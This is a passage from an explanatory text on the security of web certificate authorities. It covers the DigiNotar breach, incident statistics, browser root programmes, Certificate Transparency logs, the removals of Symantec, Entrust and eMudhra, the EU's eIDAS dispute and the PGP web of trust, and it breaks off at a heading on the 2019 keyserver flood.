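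They had missed a certificate for \*.google.com, which worked for Gmail and Google's other services. Its only trace at DigiNotar was a serial number in a deleted file. DigiNotar could not revoke it, because an authority can revoke only the certificates it knows about. When a browser checked an unknown serial number, DigiNotar's server could report the certificate as good, which was standard practice at the time.

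The number of such queries rose sharply from 4 August. By the evening of 29 August, the server had approved the false Google certificate 654,313 times, for 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the queries came from Iran, and most of the other addresses that Hoogstraaten and colleagues sampled belonged to relay services that hide a user's location. The number of addresses only roughly indicates the number of victims, because several people can share one address and some older browsers did not send these queries.

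The attackers probably planted false entries in the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses. When a victim tried to open Gmail, the browser connected to the attackers' server, which presented the false certificate and passed the browser's checks. The attackers could collect passwords and read stored emails. They could also reset the victims' passwords for other services, such as Facebook, because those services send reset links by email.

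A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on 28 August, forty days after DigiNotar first found false certificates, when he posted on a Google help forum that Chrome was refusing to open Gmail. Google had built an extra check into Chrome, known as *pinning*, that accepted only certain keys for Google's own sites. The false certificate passed every ordinary check but failed this one. Customers of a bank whose keys were not pinned would have seen no warning.

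DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September, the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company, and a director acting for the state took over its operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then stopped. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court declared it bankrupt a day later.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues traced the intruder to Iran and concluded that the aim of the attack was to spy on Iranians. The man who claimed the attack said he wanted to punish the Dutch government for the massacre of 8,000 Muslims by Serbian soldiers sixteen years earlier. The investigators also found a signature that had appeared after the Comodo breach. One address that had visited DigiNotar's hacked web server also sent the first three queries about the Google certificate, which links the intrusion to the interception. Their public report does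 not name who carried out either.

### Attacks, errors and misconduct

Few recorded failures of certificate authorities involved hacking like DigiNotar's. *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)*, by Serrano, Hadan and Camp, classified 379 incidents from 2001 to early 2019, most of them from the public bug tracker of Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser. Only 11 (2.9%) involved hacking of an authority or one of its partners, and nine of those happened in 2011. The study also separately examined 33 incidents in which an authority issued false certificates or might have done so.

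| Cause | All 379 incidents | The 33 involving false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 91 | 9 |
| Misunderstanding or ignorance of the rules | 69 | 1 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 3 |
| Human error | 37 | 0 |
| Faulty internal procedure | 29 | 0 |
| Poor checks on applicants | 24 | 15 |
| Poor security | 15 | 5 |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 0 |

The most common incident was a certificate with a field that broke the industry's rules, which is usually harmless to users. Nearly half of the false-certificate incidents arose because an authority checked applicants badly, so an attacker might have obtained a false certificate just by requesting one. Business decisions made up about 14% of the total, and in most of these the authority knew the rules but put its own interests first. Some authorities backdated certificates to evade a ban on an obsolete algorithm, and some sold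 certificates for intercepting traffic.

These figures count authorities' failures without weighting them by harm, so the DigiNotar breach counts the same as a misformatted certificate field. They also exclude any failures that authorities kept hidden. Authorities themselves reported only 67 of the 379 incidents.

Authorities found their own problems in 9% of the 1,690 incidents in the WebPKI Observatory's larger set, which covers 2014 to 2025. Unmitigated Risk reports that governance failures, such as missing a disclosure deadline, rose from 21% of incidents in 2019 to 60% in 2025. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)* likewise found that the largest group of problems involved how authorities prepare and publish compliance information.

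More serious failures still occur. In September 2025, researchers found three wrongly issued certificates, and then nine more, for 1.1.1.1, a Cloudflare service that looks up website addresses for millions of users (Goodin, 2025, *The number of mis-issued 1.1.1.1 certificates grows. Here's the latest*). Fina, a small authority that only some software makers trusted, had issued them. According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could search public records of certificates for authorities with a history of such mistakes, then target the weakest.

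### Why site owners could not buy safety

If each of the 683 organisations had only a 0.1% chance of a breach in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach that year would be about 50%. If a bank moved to an authority with half the usual risk, its customers would be no safer, because an attacker could still use any of the others. If the bank instead persuaded its existing authority to halve the risk there, the chance of at least one breach across all the organisations would fall only from 49.51% to 49.48%.

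Site owners have tried to limit which authorities can vouch for them. APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) describes a form of pinning in which a website told browsers which keys to accept on later visits. Browser makers removed it because it did not protect a user's first visit and a mistake could lock visitors out of the site. A site owner can also publish a *CAA record*, which lists the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. Authorities have had to obey these records since 2017, but browsers do not check them, so an intruder who controls an authority's signing server, as at DigiNotar, can ignore them.

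The authorities had weak incentives to fix this. *Security Collapse of the HTTPS Market*, a paper that Schneier (2014) quotes in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, argued that authorities could conceal breaches while customers and users bore the damage. *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, by Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues, found that the market was highly concentrated. It did not find the race to the bottom that one might expect if buyers who cannot judge security choose the cheapest certificate.

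The largest certificate authorities were hard to punish because so many websites depended on them. In 2013, three organisations controlled 75% of trusted certificates. Durumeric and colleagues calculated that if a thief stole the key of one particular intermediate authority, 26% of secure websites would immediately need new certificates. If a browser maker had stopped trusting such an authority, its users would have seen warnings on a large part of the web. Comodo stayed in business after its breach and now trades as Sectigo, though browser makers did later remove Symantec, another large authority.

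DigiNotar was small enough for browser makers to drop within days, but removing it was still awkward. Investigators could not shut down two of its systems because the Dutch tax and customs administration depended on them, and certificates for the tax service stayed in use after most of the others had gone. An authority's size affects how hard it is to remove, but not which websites an attacker could impersonate after breaching it. *The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, an episode of the podcast Root Causes, makes a similar point about active certificates.

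Removing a certificate authority has usually been slow. In the WebPKI Observatory's data, the median time between an authority's first recorded incident and its removal was 3.2 years. In 10 of the 16 removals, the authority already had a documented pattern of problems.

### Many suppliers, each with the whole power

Having many authorities also has advantages. When browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar after its 2011 breach, its customers could switch to a competitor. If DigiNotar had been the only authority, browser makers could not have dropped it without cutting off every secure website. A sole authority could also have charged what it liked, and its home government would have had power over the whole web.

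The system also allowed new authorities to enter. According to *Certificate authority*, a group that included the EFF, Mozilla and Cisco announced the free authority Let's Encrypt in November 2014. TechnologyChecker's *Certificate Authority Market Share 2026* (2026) reports that it was issuing 54.5% of all certificates by June 2026. Issuance figures are higher for authorities whose certificates expire quickly, but *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) found a similar share, 52%, among the certificates it collected from websites. Competition ended the old authorities' dominance but produced a supplier that would be extremely hard to remove.

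These benefits come from letting site owners choose among authorities, which does not require giving every authority power over every site. Adding authorities increased the danger because each new one could vouch for any website on its own. In *CAge*, Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman (2013) objected that this violates the principle of least privilege, under which each party gets only the powers it needs, and proposed restricting each authority's scope. Microsoft applied a limited version of this idea, confining government authorities to government domains and their own countries. Such a rule would have stopped a Dutch government authority from vouching for google.com, but not a commercial one like DigiNotar, which had customers of many kinds.

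Grepular's *Solving the SSL CA Debacle Using Multi-Signed Certs* suggested another option, which was for browsers to require signatures from several authorities, perhaps three. If each of 683 organisations had a 0.1% risk of being breached in a year, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of breaching three, compared with 50% for one. A government might compel three authorities under its influence to sign, so Grepular proposed that no two signers should answer to the same power. A site with four signatures could also keep working if a browser maker dropped one of its authorities. But site owners would have had to deal with several authorities for every certificate, and browsers continued to accept a single signature.

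The hospital group could apply the same distinction when it buys monitoring software. It might keep contracts with three suppliers so that it can replace any of them, and configure its servers to accept updates to each monitor only from the supplier that made it.

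## Browser makers and public logs as checks on certificate authorities

After DigiNotar's collapse in 2011, most of the pressure on certificate authorities came from the companies whose software relies on them. A *root programme* is the process by which a browser or operating-system maker decides which certificate authorities its users trust. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the four that matter most, which makes them the web's coordinators, though nobody elected or appointed them. An authority that all four reject has almost no market left for website certificates.

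### How browser makers gained the power

Browsers have included lists of trusted authorities since the 1990s. In 2005, authorities and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum to agree on common rules, and its first general requirements for website certificates took effect in 2012. A proposal in the forum needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and more than half of the browser makers, so the authorities formally have a veto.

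Certificate authorities can veto proposals in the CA/Browser Forum, but this has not stopped browser makers from imposing limits themselves. In September 2019, the authorities voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about thirteen months, though every browser maker that voted supported it. A few months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject longer-lasting certificates issued from September 2020 onwards, and Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. The authorities had little choice but to comply, because few customers would buy a certificate that iPhones reject. When Apple proposed in 2025 to shorten the limit in stages to 47 days, no member of the forum voted against it.

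Google's browser, Chrome, originally used the list of trusted certificate authorities that came with the user's operating system. In 2022 Google began replacing that list with its own, except on iPhones, where Apple does not allow it. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, an authority's value to Chrome users must exceed the risk of keeping it on the list. Google's rules can also change products that have little to do with browsing. ZeroSSL, a certificate authority, used to issue certificates that a computer could also present when connecting to someone else's server. It stopped issuing them in October 2025 because Chrome was going to accept only authorities dedicated to identifying websites.

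Separate lists of trusted authorities limit how far one bad decision spreads. In July 2014, Google reported that an Indian government body had issued unauthorised certificates for several Google domains. Woodfield (2014) explained in *Indian CA Issues Rogue Certificates* that most Windows programs accepted the certificates because Microsoft trusted the Indian root, and Chrome on Windows still relied on Microsoft's list. Firefox and Safari had their own lists, which did not include the Indian root.

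### Symantec and Entrust

In 2015, Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities, with about 30% of the web's valid certificates. That September, Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested in a public log. Symantec said its staff had made the certificate during testing, and later found more than two thousand other improper test certificates. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

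In January 2017, the researcher Andrew Ayer found more wrongly issued Symantec certificates in the logs. Symantec at first identified 127, but Google's engineers concluded that at least 30,000 were affected, because Symantec had let partner companies check applicants without proper supervision. Symantec called Google's statements "exaggerated and misleading". On 23 March, Google proposed gradually withdrawing trust in Symantec's certificates, and the browser makers settled on a timetable after months of public argument.

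Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which began issuing replacements from its own systems in December 2017. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, which Symantec had not been required to log. It stopped accepting the rest in October 2018. Mozilla postponed its own final step that month because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used certificates that Firefox would have rejected.

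Google Chrome dropped Entrust over a series of smaller failures. TechRadar's *Google Chrome is dropping support for a key privacy system* describes a prolonged failure to follow the rules and fix problems. In one case from early 2024, Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with a missing field and delayed revoking them because doing so would have inconvenienced its customers. The missing field endangered nobody, but the delay raised the question of whether Entrust would revoke certificates promptly in an emergency.

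Google again acted first, announcing its decision on 27 June 2024, and Mozilla followed about a month later. Google moved its cut-off from the beginning of November to 12 November to coincide with a new version of Chrome, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). Chrome kept accepting certificates issued before the cut-off until they expired, so Entrust's customers could switch at their next renewal.

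This gentler method needs a reliable way to tell when an authority issued a certificate. Chrome uses the date on a receipt from a public log, because the authority writes the date in the certificate itself, and authorities have backdated certificates before.

### How a public log works

A *transparency log* is a public record to which entries can be added but not removed or altered without detection. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency, a system of such logs for website certificates, after the DigiNotar breach. Chrome has required logging for all new certificates since 2018, and Apple introduced a similar requirement that year. Firefox followed in 2025. Issuing a certificate now goes like this:

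1. The authority prepares a draft of the certificate and sends it to several logs.
2. Each log's server returns a *signed certificate timestamp*, a receipt in which the operator promises to add the certificate to the log, usually within 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the receipts into the finished certificate and signs it.
4. The log operators add the certificate to their public records.
5. A visitor's browser checks the signatures on the receipts and rejects the certificate if it has too few.
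6. Website owners, researchers and commercial services search the logs for certificates that nobody should have issued.

The Japanese blogger Jxck (2026) points out in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか* that an attacker who captures a certificate authority must log a false certificate for browsers to accept it, but logging it gives the victim a chance to find it.

The logs rely on *hashes*, which are short fingerprints that software calculates from data. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Suppose a log contains four certificates, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each certificate, then hashes the results for A and B together to get AB, and does the same for C and D to get CD. It then hashes AB and CD together to get a single top hash, ABCD. This structure is called a *hash tree* or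 Merkle tree. The log's operator signs the top hash together with the time and the number of entries.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of D and the combined hash AB. Anyone who has C can hash it, combine the result with D's hash to get CD, and combine that with AB. If the final hash matches the signed top hash, C is in the log. This *inclusion proof* takes two hashes for a log of four certificates and only about thirty for a log of a billion.

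A *consistency proof* shows that an operator has only added entries. Suppose the log grows from four certificates to eight. The new top hash combines ABCD, the old top hash, with EFGH, the combined hash of the four new certificates. Someone who kept the old top hash can ask for EFGH, combine the two, and check that the result matches the new top hash. If the operator has since deleted or altered B, it will not match.

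These proofs don't stop an operator from keeping two logs, one with a false certificate to show a victim's browser and one without it to show everyone else. Each log would pass every consistency check on its own. People can detect this only by comparing the signed top hashes they have received, which most browsers do not do routinely. Chrome sends Google a small sample of the receipts it encounters, and Google checks that the certificates are in the logs. This sampling makes a large deception risky but could miss an attack on a few people.

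The hospital group could use the same design for its alarm threshold. In the example of the dishonest administrator, he made both changes to the threshold and deleted the records within one weekend. If the patient-safety body had saved the top hash on Friday afternoon and checked it against Monday's, the two hashes would have been consistent, because neither would have covered the weekend's entries. However, if the monitor accepted a new threshold only with signed receipts from two outside log operators, the administrator would have to reveal the change before it took effect.

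### Who runs the logs

Chrome currently requires receipts from at least two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days, and from three for longer ones. The logs must belong to at least two different operators. Until 2022, one of the receipts had to come from a log run by Google.

By late 2025, Chrome's list included eight log operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo, Let's Encrypt, TrustAsia, Geomys and IPng Networks. If each independently had a 1% chance of being captured in a year, there would be a 7.7% chance that at least one was captured and a 0.27% chance that at least two were. A hidden attack also requires a false certificate, so the attacker would normally have to capture three organisations: a certificate authority and two log operators. However, five of the eight operators also run certificate authorities. An attacker who controlled all of DigiCert, for instance, could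 issue both a false certificate and a receipt for it, and would then need to capture only one more operator.

In May 2020, intruders used a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers, to break into a machine behind one of DigiCert's logs. DigiCert stopped using the log because the intruders might have obtained its signing key. Other log operators could have been using Salt too, so the same flaw could have compromised several logs.

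Google also decides which logs Chrome accepts. Some app developers rely on its list of approved logs, but Google's *Certificate Transparency* warns them not to, and says that the company will do nothing to fix apps that break when it changes the list. Two receipts from different operators protect well against a dishonest log, but not against a dishonest Google, which could add any log to Chrome's list.

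### Eighteen months in plain view

The Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve false certificates for Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1 service between February 2024 and August 2025. They were in the public logs, but nobody raised the alarm until September 2025, about eighteen months after the first one.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the certificates, because it operates logs and offers customers alerts about new certificates for their domains. It admitted that these alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses like 1.1.1.1, and that it had not turned them on for all of its own domains, partly because they were too noisy. Fina said that it had issued the certificates by mistake during internal testing and that the private keys had never left its control. Apple, Google and Mozilla did not trust Fina, but Microsoft did, so some Windows software would have accepted the certificates.

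Without the logs, the certificates might never have been discovered. But a log of billions of certificates is useful only to someone who knows which ones are wrong, and in this case that was mainly Cloudflare. A patient-safety body that receives every change to the hospital's settings would have the same problem if nobody there had the time and knowledge to review them.

### A private key with the value 4

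On 17 October 2026, a security researcher known as Wayne reported that anyone could calculate the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. The keys should have been random numbers more than 100 digits long. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, found that all eight were smaller than 256, and one was 4. An attacker needed at most 255 guesses to get a key that could sign a certificate for any website. Another authority, Sectigo, had also signed all eight certificates, so software that trusted Sectigo would accept them even if eMudhra was not on its list of trusted authorities.

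The keys dated from a ceremony on 30 April 2025, at which staff generated a batch of keys under controlled conditions. *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (Markovic, 2026) reports the company's explanation that a faulty script had created a second, weaker set of keys with similar labels. *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that two independent audits missed the problem. As Helme noted, the certificates looked normal, and the only way to discover the weakness was to try guessing the keys.

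An earlier clue came in June 2025, when Sectigo told eMudhra that the signatures on its lists of revoked certificates did not verify for six intermediate certificates (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). That would happen if a certificate contained one key and eMudhra signed the list with another, though it could have other causes. In November 2025, Google reviewed eMudhra's filings for its root programme and found that the company had taken about ten weeks to disclose some certificates created in July 2024, although the rules allowed seven days, according to Mozilla Bugzilla. The company also had tiny keys that were easy to guess. The auditors, Sectigo and the root programmes were separate organisations, but apparently none of them had thought to test for such keys.

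Once the compromise was reported, the browser makers moved fast. Google received the report at 18:05 UTC, according to its *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), and Chrome blocked the keys that evening without users having to update or restart it. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and finished blocking the certificates in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's message to the Mozilla community, *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. eMudhra revoked the certificates on 18 October, Apple blocked them on the 19th, and Microsoft did so on the 20th. In 2011, by contrast, forty days passed between when DigiNotar discovered false certificates and when they were publicly exposed.

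Public logs probably protected most browser users even before the block. No website certificate signed with the weak keys had ever appeared in a log, so Chrome would have rejected a forged one. Much other software, such as curl, which developers use to download files, generally checks neither the logs nor whether an authority has revoked a certificate. Many of these programs take their list of trusted authorities from Mozilla, so on 20 October Mozilla removed the eMudhra root from that list, knowing that this would cut some users off from working websites. Apple fixed its command-line tools on 9 November, more than three weeks after the report.

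Trust in eMudhra's other root ended a few weeks later. On 22 October the company announced that it would leave the global website certificate business, a withdrawal it called voluntary (eMudhra, 2026). On 7 November it revoked eight more intermediate certificates. Their keys were strong, but the keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer outside the protected device, and eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules in handling them. *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline for the G1* (2026) relates that the incident report stated there were no known cases of misuse.

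Google acted against the remaining root because eMudhra had not convincingly answered questions about its keys. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set a cut-off at the end of 16 November, based on the earliest log receipt in each certificate. Microsoft was stricter, scheduling its Edge browser to stop trusting four eMudhra roots by default on the same day.

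| | Symantec | Entrust | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Wrongly issued certificates, unsupervised partners | Years of broken rules and promises | Guessable keys, then unconvincing answers |
| First browser maker to act | Google, March 2017 | Google, June 2024 | Google, October 2026 |
| Time from first announcement or report to Chrome's final step | 19 months | 4½ months | Hours for the weak keys, a month for the last root |
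| Existing certificates in Chrome | Rejected in two stages | Accepted until they expired | Weak keys blocked, one root removed, the other's logged certificates accepted |

Acting so quickly caused disruption. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, announced on 10 November that the eMudhra authority it relied on was no longer viable. It later asked institutions to replace the affected certificates by the end of 16 November. Users complained that Firefox could not load two Indian government websites, and Mozilla's staff linked those complaints to Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* ticket. Greig reports that India's technology ministry defended the company and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering", although the government's own cybersecurity agency had warned that attackers could use the keys to impersonate websites.

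### Checking a website from several places

Logs and root programmes deal with authorities that have already issued a bad certificate. A newer rule makes it harder to trick an honest authority into issuing one.

A certificate authority usually checks that an applicant controls a website by fetching a file from it. An attacker can defeat this check by tampering with internet routing. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and they mostly accept these announcements without verifying them. If the attacker's network announces that it can reach a bank's addresses, the authority's request may go to the attacker, who supplies the expected file and receives a genuine certificate for the bank.

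In 2018, Henry Birge-Lee and colleagues at Princeton University carried out such attacks against their own domains and obtained certificates from five leading authorities. In February 2022, criminals rerouted traffic for a server that supplied code to the South Korean cryptocurrency service KLAYswap, obtained a certificate for the server, and stole about $1.9 million.

Certificate authorities can counter this by repeating the check from several distant places on the internet. A false route often reaches only some networks, so the attacker may fool a computer in Frankfurt while one in Singapore still reaches the real bank. Let's Encrypt began doing this in February 2020. Birge-Lee and colleagues tested the method with simulations and with real attacks on their own addresses. They found that it stopped the vast majority of routing attacks and caused hardly any delay or extra failures for honest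 applicants.

The CA/Browser Forum made the checks compulsory in stages. From March 2025, authorities had to perform them, and from 15 September 2025 they could not issue a certificate if too many of the results disagreed. The minimum number of remote locations rose from two to three in March 2026 and to four in June, and will reach five on 15 December 2026. The locations must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and those that agree must cover at least two of the five regions used to allocate internet addresses. With up to five locations, only one may disagree. Under the current minimum of four, an attacker has to fool the authority's main computer and at least three remote ones, up from one remote computer when the minimum was two.

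Checks from different locations are independent only if the attacker is far from the website. In 2023, someone intercepted connections to the Russian messaging service jabber.ru for months, apparently from inside the networks of its hosting companies in Germany, and obtained valid certificates from Let's Encrypt. Every location would have reached the same impostor, because the interception happened directly in front of the real server. The certificates were in the public logs, but the operators noticed the attack only when one of the certificates expired. Some false routes also spread across the whole internet and misdirect the checks from every location. The method also doesn't stop a captured authority, which can skip the checks.

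### A rule for the whole web

On 3 December 2026, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities' ECDSA P-256 keys, a widely used type, from 15 March 2027. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) presents this as part of a faster move towards cryptography that quantum computers cannot break. Visitors to a site that depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Site owners have just over three months to find out whether they are affected and obtain a new certificate from an authority that uses another type of key. *Chrome's March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (Pogorelec, 2026) notes that owners must check every authority in the chain, including intermediate ones.

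The announcement gives "increased urgency" as the reason for the deadline but does not describe a particular weakness in P-256. Google may well be right to hurry, but the decision affects certificate authorities and site owners around the world, who have no vote on it. A site owner who disagrees can keep the old certificate, but Chrome users, roughly two-thirds of the web's visitors, will then see a warning.

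Google is also planning a new kind of certificate based on hash trees. According to Google, an authority would sign one top hash for perhaps millions of certificates, and each site would present a short proof that its certificate is in the tree. Logging would then be part of issuing a certificate. Most other major browser makers support the design, but here too the timetable depends heavily on Chrome.

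### The dispute over Article 45

European governments had already objected to leaving such decisions to browser makers. In June 2021, the European Commission proposed a revision of eIDAS, the EU's regulation on electronic identification. Article 45 of the proposal would require browsers to recognise a type of website certificate that includes the site owner's verified legal identity. Authorities supervised by EU member states would issue these certificates, and browsers would have to display the identity clearly.

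Supporters wanted to help people see which company was behind a website. They also argued that a handful of American organisations should not be able to overrule certificate authorities that European regulators had examined and approved. In 2019, browser makers had removed the special display for a similar type of certificate after finding that users rarely noticed it, so European certificate authorities had lost a product.

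Browser makers and security researchers replied that the proposal would bring back the danger that DigiNotar had exposed. Any of the 27 member states could approve an authority, and browsers would have to accept it for every website in the world. The text also appeared to forbid browser makers from adding security requirements, which might have included public logging. In November 2023, more than 500 researchers signed an open letter warning that the law could let governments intercept their citizens' web traffic. The Commission denied that this was its purpose, but a future government, or someone who broke into one of the authorities, could still have used such a rule to intercept traffic.

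The final regulation, in force since May 2024, is a compromise. Browsers must recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity, but according to the preamble, browser makers may still secure connections in the way they consider most appropriate. Under one design, a site keeps its ordinary certificate for the encrypted connection and adds a second, government-approved one that only supplies the owner's name. A browser maker with substantiated security concerns about a certificate may act against it, but must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status unchanged, it must ask the browser maker to lift its measures. The regulation does not make clear what happens if the browser maker refuses.

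The Fina case gives some support to the researchers' view. Fina belongs to the Croatian state and had EU approval, but three of the four main root programmes did not include it, so their users were never exposed to its false certificates for 1.1.1.1. However, those three programmes had all trusted eMudhra.

### Reduced capture, easier blocking

A website needs a certificate that works in every major browser, so the authority that issues it needs the approval of all four root programmes. Any one of them can make an authority commercially useless by removing it. This asymmetry makes capture harder and blocking easier. The same asymmetry makes sense for the hospital's alarm threshold, where loosening oversight takes several signatures and tightening it takes one.

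Since 2011, root programmes have removed authorities that were too big for their customers to punish, and the logs supplied much of the evidence. Root programmes have also resisted governments. In 2019, Kazakhstan told its citizens to install a root certificate that would have let the government read their encrypted traffic, and Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked the certificate even for people who had installed it. Nobody can say how many attacks the system has prevented, because the number of false certificates that went unnoticed before the logs existed is unknown.

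Choosing certificate authorities also gave browser makers limited new power to harm their users. Users already had to trust the browser maker, because a dishonest one could always have shipped an update that ignored certificates altogether, so giving it this job added no new trust domain. Giving the job to a separate international body would have added one, and an attacker could then have captured either that body or the browser maker.

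Browser makers gained more power to impose decisions on everyone else. Google makes the most popular browser and also runs a certificate authority, several logs and some of the largest websites, so it can set requirements for its own competitors. The public files on Symantec, Entrust and eMudhra contain good reasons for removing them, but a company with so many roles could abuse its power in less obvious cases. The four major browser makers are also all based in the United States. They are separate trust domains against a thief, but a single American law or court order may bind all of them.

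Several things restrain browser makers. Removing an authority breaks websites, and users tend to blame the browser, which is why Mozilla delayed its last step against Symantec. Other browser makers can decline to follow a bad decision. A business that disagrees with Chrome about eMudhra can explicitly trust eMudhra's root certificate on its own computers, although a dishonest administrator could also use this exception. Much of the process is also public. Anyone can read Mozilla's files on an authority and ask it questions, and the volunteers at anoni.net found the November cut-off for eMudhra in the source code of Chrome and Firefox before they could find an announcement of it.

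Few of these constraints would apply to a coordinator for the hospital's monitor. If one company chose the key holders, approved the logs and wrote the software, the pharmacists could not compare its decisions with those of rivals or quickly switch to another monitor. The hospital would have to impose constraints by contract, for example by requiring the company to publish its decisions and its reasons, and by keeping a second supplier ready to take over.

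## Why webs of trust and user-chosen notaries did not spread

If four browser makers have too much power over trust on the internet, users could decide for themselves whom to trust. PGP, an encryption program from 1991, lets people vouch for one another's keys. Convergence, a browser add-on from 2011, let users choose who checked websites' certificates. Neither relied on a single organisation whose capture would endanger everyone, but few people used either as its designers intended.

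### Vouching for other people's keys

Phil Zimmermann released PGP so that ordinary people could encrypt and sign their email. Anyone can make a key and label it with someone else's name, so a sender needs to know that a key belongs to the right person. PGP relies on a *web of trust*, in which users sign one another's keys to vouch for identity. Avoiding central authorities was a specific goal of the design, according to Linux.com's *PGP Web of Trust*. The free program GnuPG follows the same standard, OpenPGP.

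Before two people sign each other's keys, they usually meet, show each other identity documents and read out hashes of their keys. They then publish their signatures, traditionally on a *keyserver*, a public directory of keys. At "key-signing parties", dozens of people do this in one evening.

A user has to judge separately whether a key belongs to the person it names, which is its *validity*, and whether that person checks carefully before signing other people's keys, which is a matter of *trust*. Anna may be certain that a key is her brother's without relying on him to inspect a stranger's passport. O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority* warns that most people confuse the two, and even experts sometimes do.

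A later article in the Linux Foundation's Linux.com series explains that, by default, GnuPG accepts a key as valid if Anna signed it herself, if one person she fully trusts signed it, or if three people she marginally trusts signed it. The signers' own keys must also be valid, and the chain back to Anna can have at most five steps.

Suppose Anna has met Ben, Carla, David and Emil and signed their keys. She trusts Ben fully and the other three marginally. She then downloads five more keys.

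| Name on the key | Signers | Does Anna's program accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Farah | Ben | Yes, because she trusts Ben fully |
| Grace | Carla, David | No, because two marginal signatures are too few |
| Hugo | Carla, David, Emil | Yes, because three are enough |
| Ivan | Farah | No, because Anna has not said that she trusts Farah |
| Hugo (a forgery) | 100 invented people | No, because Anna trusts none of them |

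If Anna decides to trust Farah fully, Ivan's key becomes valid through a chain from Anna to Ben to Farah to Ivan. If Emil revokes his key, Hugo's key has only two signatures left and stops being valid. Inventing a thousand more signers would not make the forger's key valid, which is why Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust*, considered such mass forgery an unlikely attack.

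Anna's program accepts a key signed by either three marginally trusted contacts or one fully trusted contact. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of tricking each of her four contacts into signing a false key, the chance of tricking all three marginally trusted ones is 0.0125%. But the chance of getting a false key past her program is still 5.01%, almost entirely because Ben's signature is enough by itself. At least a mistake by Ben harms only people who rely on him, whereas the DigiNotar breach endangered everyone whose browser trusted the company.

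All of this assumes that Anna fills in the trust settings. The GnuPG wiki says that most people don't want to, and that without these settings the program verifies only the keys they have signed themselves.

### What beginners made of PGP

Whitten and Tygar (1999), in *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, tested PGP 5.0 on twelve people who were used to email but new to security. Participants played political campaign staff who had 90 minutes to send secret plans to five colleagues in signed and encrypted emails. Only four participants succeeded. Kafura (2009) reports in *Usability Studies* that a quarter accidentally sent the secret unencrypted. Seven participants encrypted messages with their own public keys, so their colleagues could not read them.

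Later versions of PGP did not do much better. When Sheng, Broderick and colleagues tested PGP 9 with a few novices in 2006, none managed to verify a key. In 2015, researchers asked ten pairs of people to exchange encrypted email with Mailvelope, a browser extension for PGP. Nine pairs failed, and only one of those got as far as exchanging public keys, as BuzzFeed News reported. One participant would have given up after five minutes and phoned the other person.

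A 2005 experiment with 43 beginners had better results. Its software created keys automatically, remembered each correspondent's key and warned users if that key changed. This approach, called *trust on first use*, does not require users to vouch for one another. It made participants less likely to fall for forged messages, although an attacker who wrote from a new address could still fool many of them.

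These were small studies of people using the software for the first time, so they don't show how someone would manage after a month of practice. They also understate the difficulty of the web of trust, because most participants failed before they had to decide whom to trust as an introducer.

### A well-connected minority

To measure how far the web of trust had spread, Ulrich and colleagues downloaded the keyservers' entire database as of December 2009. It contained 2.7 million keys, but only 325,410 valid ones had ever signed another key or received a signature. The largest set in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other contained 44,952 keys, under 2% of all keys in the database. That set had grown from 3,100 keys in 1996, according to *PGP Web of Trust Statistics*.

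Ulrich and colleagues found that the web of trust did not depend on a few hubs, contrary to what earlier researchers had thought. After they removed the 240 best-connected keys, 40,000 keys were still connected, and they had to remove about 5,000 to halve the core. Removing the keys of three organisations that had signed keys in bulk, including the German publisher Heise, also did little damage.

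However, this tests what happens when keys disappear, not when someone steals them. A stolen hub key stays in the web, and the thief can use it to sign false keys. Long chains are also unreliable. The average distance between two keys in the core was about six steps, more than GnuPG's limit of five. A five-step chain depends on four introducers besides the user, and if there is a 5% chance that each has signed a false key, the chain has a 19% chance of being wrong. Several independent chains would help, but most keys in the core had only one or two signatures, so their users often had to rely on a single chain.

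Ulrich and colleagues concluded that the web probably worked well among people who were close to one another and signed keys often. They advised newcomers to get a signature from a member of the core or from one of the three bulk signers, which they called certificate authorities. The advice was sensible, but PGP's designers had wanted a system that did not need such authorities.

### The keyserver flood of 2019

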